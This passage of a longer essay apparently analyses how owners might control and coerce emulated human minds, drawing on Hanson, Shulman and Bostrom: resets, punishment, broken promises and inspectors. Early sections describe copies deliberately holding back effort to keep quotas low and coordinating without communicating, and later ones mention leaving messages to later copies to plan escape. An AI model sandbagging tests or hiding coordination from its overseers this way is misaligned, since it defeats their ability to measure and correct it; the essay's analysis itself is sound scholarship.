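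Philosophers disagree about whether a copy in this position should try hard. Causal decision theorists would say it should, because its choice has no effect on the others. Evidential decision theorists would treat its choice as evidence of what the others are doing. On their view, it should hold back if it is more than about 82 per cent sure that the others will make the same choice and expects them to do the opposite otherwise.

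Slaves who wanted to keep a quota low had to trust one another not to work faster. Copies of an emulated mind might settle on the same false limit without communicating, and their matching results wouldn't look suspicious because the owner would expect copies to perform alike.

However, the owner needs only one copy to try hard. If each of the 30 had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, there would be a 79 per cent chance that at least one did. He could make the copies' choices less alike by giving them different instructions or different accounts of what the test was for. He could also disguise the test as ordinary work. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality. He thinks those in unusual situations will suspect a simulation and be especially loyal. But they would have a reason to work slowly if they thought the owner was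 testing their ability rather than their loyalty.

A copy might also hold back for the sake of later copies. Suppose 10,000 of them will work under the quota, and raising it from 20 to 40 leaves each worse off by 4. If one copy alone tries hard, it gains 2.7 for itself and the later copies lose 40,000 in total. It would hold back if it cared about each later copy at least one fifteen-thousandth as much as about itself. The owner could use a worse threat. If trying hard saved the copy from pain that it would give up 1,000 to avoid, it would hold back only if it cared about each later copy at least about a fortieth as much as about itself.

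Threatening to delete members of the self-sacrificing groups that Shulman (2010) describes would hardly make them reveal what their group could do. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that he dies. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something they won't remember, not as death. If so, Caplan's life-or-death incentives would not frighten them much, and owners would have to rely on pain.

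### What a reset removes

People work less well when tired, distracted or bored. Shulman suggests saving an emulation regularly and finding the moment when it was most productive. For each short task, the owner would copy that saved state, have the copy do the work, and then delete the copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take under about an hour. Hanson expects short-lived copies to cut costs by a factor of two or three. Neither estimate rests on experience with emulations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also expected owners to find it convenient to make copies and turn them off later, according to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*.

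Owners could also choose the mood in which copies began work. Bostrom (2017), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the same book, argues that owners could adjust emulations' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, so the workers' happiness would depend on which mood was most productive. He does not claim to know whether that would be joyful eagerness or an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. He also warns that working at full effort can hurt, and imagines someone running on a steep treadmill who will get his next break in 49 years, when he dies. An owner who didn't understand brains well enough to adjust a mood could still save a worker's state on a good morning and start every copy from that state.

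A reset would also remove the worker's resentment, so punishment would cost the owner less. In the earlier model of mistaken punishment, each unit of pain costs the owner \(d\). When \(d\) was 4 and the sign of effort was wrong 30 per cent of the time, punishing cost him 18 and rewarding cost him 10.5. If he could restore an injured or angry worker from a saved state, \(d\) might fall to 0.5, and punishing would cost only 2.25. But a reset wouldn't repair work that a frightened worker had already spoiled. Fenoaltea's argument for rewarding careful work would still apply to mistakes made out of fear, though less to sabotage planned over a long period.

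Owners could use resets to find out which treatment worked best. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and copying the best performers for the next round. He also expects owners to try changes to the software. Most of these would leave copies impaired or mentally ill, and owners would delete the failures. Owners could also test incentives by starting 1,000 copies from the same saved state, threatening half of them and paying the other half. Because the two groups would start out alike, unlike the field hands and craftsmen whom historians compare, owners could learn whether fear harmed a particular kind of work.

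Resets would make it harder for emulated workers to defend what they had. Slaves on the rice coast knew the customary task and could complain, run away or slow down when an owner demanded more. Copies that start each day from the same saved state can't notice that the quota has risen since the day before. They also can't plan an escape over several days, unless they can leave messages for later copies.

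### One hour or ten years

A reset also erases whatever the worker has learned since the saved state. This hardly matters for a one-hour task that the worker already knows how to do. But if a copy lasts an hour and needs ten minutes to read its instructions, it spends a sixth of its life preparing. If the job requires 40 hours of reading, the copy can't finish the reading in time to start the work. Shulman proposes saving the worker again after it has learned what it needs, then copying that version for the remaining steps. The new version will also remember how the owner treated it during those 40 hours.

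An owner could also save an engineer's state after a ten-year career. At a thousand times human speed, ten years take less than four days, and in the running example they cost 400 in upkeep, or 0.04 per copy if 10,000 copies share the experience. An owner who saves the state in time need not lose the skill, but he can't easily keep it without the grievances. Suppose the engineer has been angry since a quarrel in his seventh year. Restoring a version from before the quarrel would also erase three years of experience, which would cost 120 to repeat, and the engineer might not learn the same things again. An owner who could edit memories might remove only the quarrel, but on Hanson's assumptions such editing would mostly be impossible.

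In the model, \(d\) therefore depends on how much the worker has learned since the last state the owner would be willing to restore. It would be close to zero for a one-hour copy, but could be high for a worker in the middle of a long project. Even an owner who had saved states from every day of the project would have more reason to treat that worker well.

Hanson raised another difficulty in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias. If every worker is a brief copy of one central mind, there may be much less innovation. Copies that work on different tasks adapt in different ways, and what they learn may be hard to combine in one mind. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a copy that specialised in it. An owner who wants specialists would have to let many copies keep their own memories for years.

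### Promises to a worker who may not remember

Erasing memory would make it easy to break promises. In the self-purchase example, the hope of freedom led a man to pay his owner 60 a year, when supervision would have brought in only 27. After six years of payments, an owner with this power could keep the money and restore the man to the day he accepted the offer. The man would remember no payments and would probably accept again. If the owner repeated this for 21 years without ever freeing him, he would collect 601 in present value, compared with 270 from supervision.

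A worker who knew that his owner could break a promise and then erase his memory of it would have little reason to trust him. Suppose half of all owners are honest and make an offer once, while the rest make it ten times to the same worker, erasing his memory each time. Only one in eleven of the offers that workers hear then comes from an honest owner. A worker who thinks he is equally likely to be hearing any of these offers will put the chance that his is honest at about 9 per cent, rather than 50. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to count. But even a worker who counts differently can't treat years without a remembered broken promise as evidence of good faith, as people normally would, because he would remember none in either case.

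The owner could also use resets to test different wordings of an offer. He could try 1,000 versions, restoring the worker after each one, and then use the version that worked best. A worker who found an offer unusually convincing would have to consider that the owner might have chosen its wording this way.

If workers distrusted promises this much, they would not work harder for later rewards. An honest owner would then get only the 27 he could get by supervision, so he might become richer if he could prove that he could not reset anyone. Threats depend less on trust because the owner can carry them out at once. But a worker who expects his owner to hurt him however well he works has no reason to obey, so the owner must still convince him that obeying will keep him safe.

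### What could replace memory

An owner could avoid the need for trust by rewarding a worker before the work begins. Suppose he gives one emulation a day's holiday, saves it that evening, and starts 10,000 copies the next morning. They would all remember the holiday, though he had given only one. A reader of Hanson's summary of slavery suggested that an owner could similarly raise one emulation under harsh punishment and copy it, so that the copies expected punishments he never had to carry out. Either method should work best with short-lived copies, which would have little time to discover whether their expectations were right.

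An emulated worker could also agree to terms before being copied. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson points out that such an agreement could settle what resources a copy would start with and when its life would end. If the worker first checked that a court had recorded the agreement, every later copy would remember checking. The owner could restore a version saved before the agreement, but that version wouldn't know about the promised rewards, so it would have no reason to work for them.

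A worker who can't expect to remember his earnings might work for money paid to someone else. Even a copy that will end within an hour may care about a free copy of itself, or about a relative. Such payments would encourage effort only if the worker could confirm that the money had arrived and that the owner couldn't take it back.

Outside records might help the worker check. Hanson expects emulations to save recordings of their lives and to want reliable records of their copy history. But an owner who controls everything a worker sees can show him false records. Hanson also describes a "safe" in which two emulations each place a short-lived copy. The copies discuss a secret, and only a yes or no comes out. A worker's copy could examine the owner's records in the safe without revealing them to the worker, but an owner who ran the safe could forge the answer.

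An inspector from outside would be harder to deceive. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest a digital inspector for private computers that, like Hanson's police spurs, would report only crimes, and would then discard its memories of the search. Owners would have less reason to refuse an inspection because their secrets would be safe. Shulman's 2010 paper applies a similar idea to treaties between countries. Teams of inspectors from both sides would regularly return to saved states, erasing what they had learned since, which would make them more acceptable to the countries they inspect. Each member could raise the alarm independently.

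Workers could rely on an inspector's findings only if a court could enforce the agreement. Hanson argues that property rights and contracts would achieve most of what Shulman expects from self-sacrificing groups, at less cost. He adds that even members of such groups would need legal protection from theft and enslavement by outsiders. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation looks comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, and much more dangerous if computing time is easy to steal. They were mainly concerned with conflict between states, but an emulation that owned the computing time it ran on, and could stop others from taking it, would also be better able to refuse a reset.

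Legal rights would do little for an emulation on a computer nobody else knew about. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society would need to monitor any hardware able to run digital minds, and to have something like child protection services for those minds. They also warn against relying on consent, because someone could design a mind to agree, or an unusually compliant person could copy himself into a huge exploited class. Even a right to die, which Hanson expects emulations will usually have, would give little protection if an owner could secretly restore a worker who had used it.

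Saved states could also help make up for a broken promise. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that people could later compensate them for restrictions imposed for safety. A court could also restore the version of a worker that remembered making the payments, and free it. A dishonest owner would try to delete that version first, so someone else would have to keep a copy.
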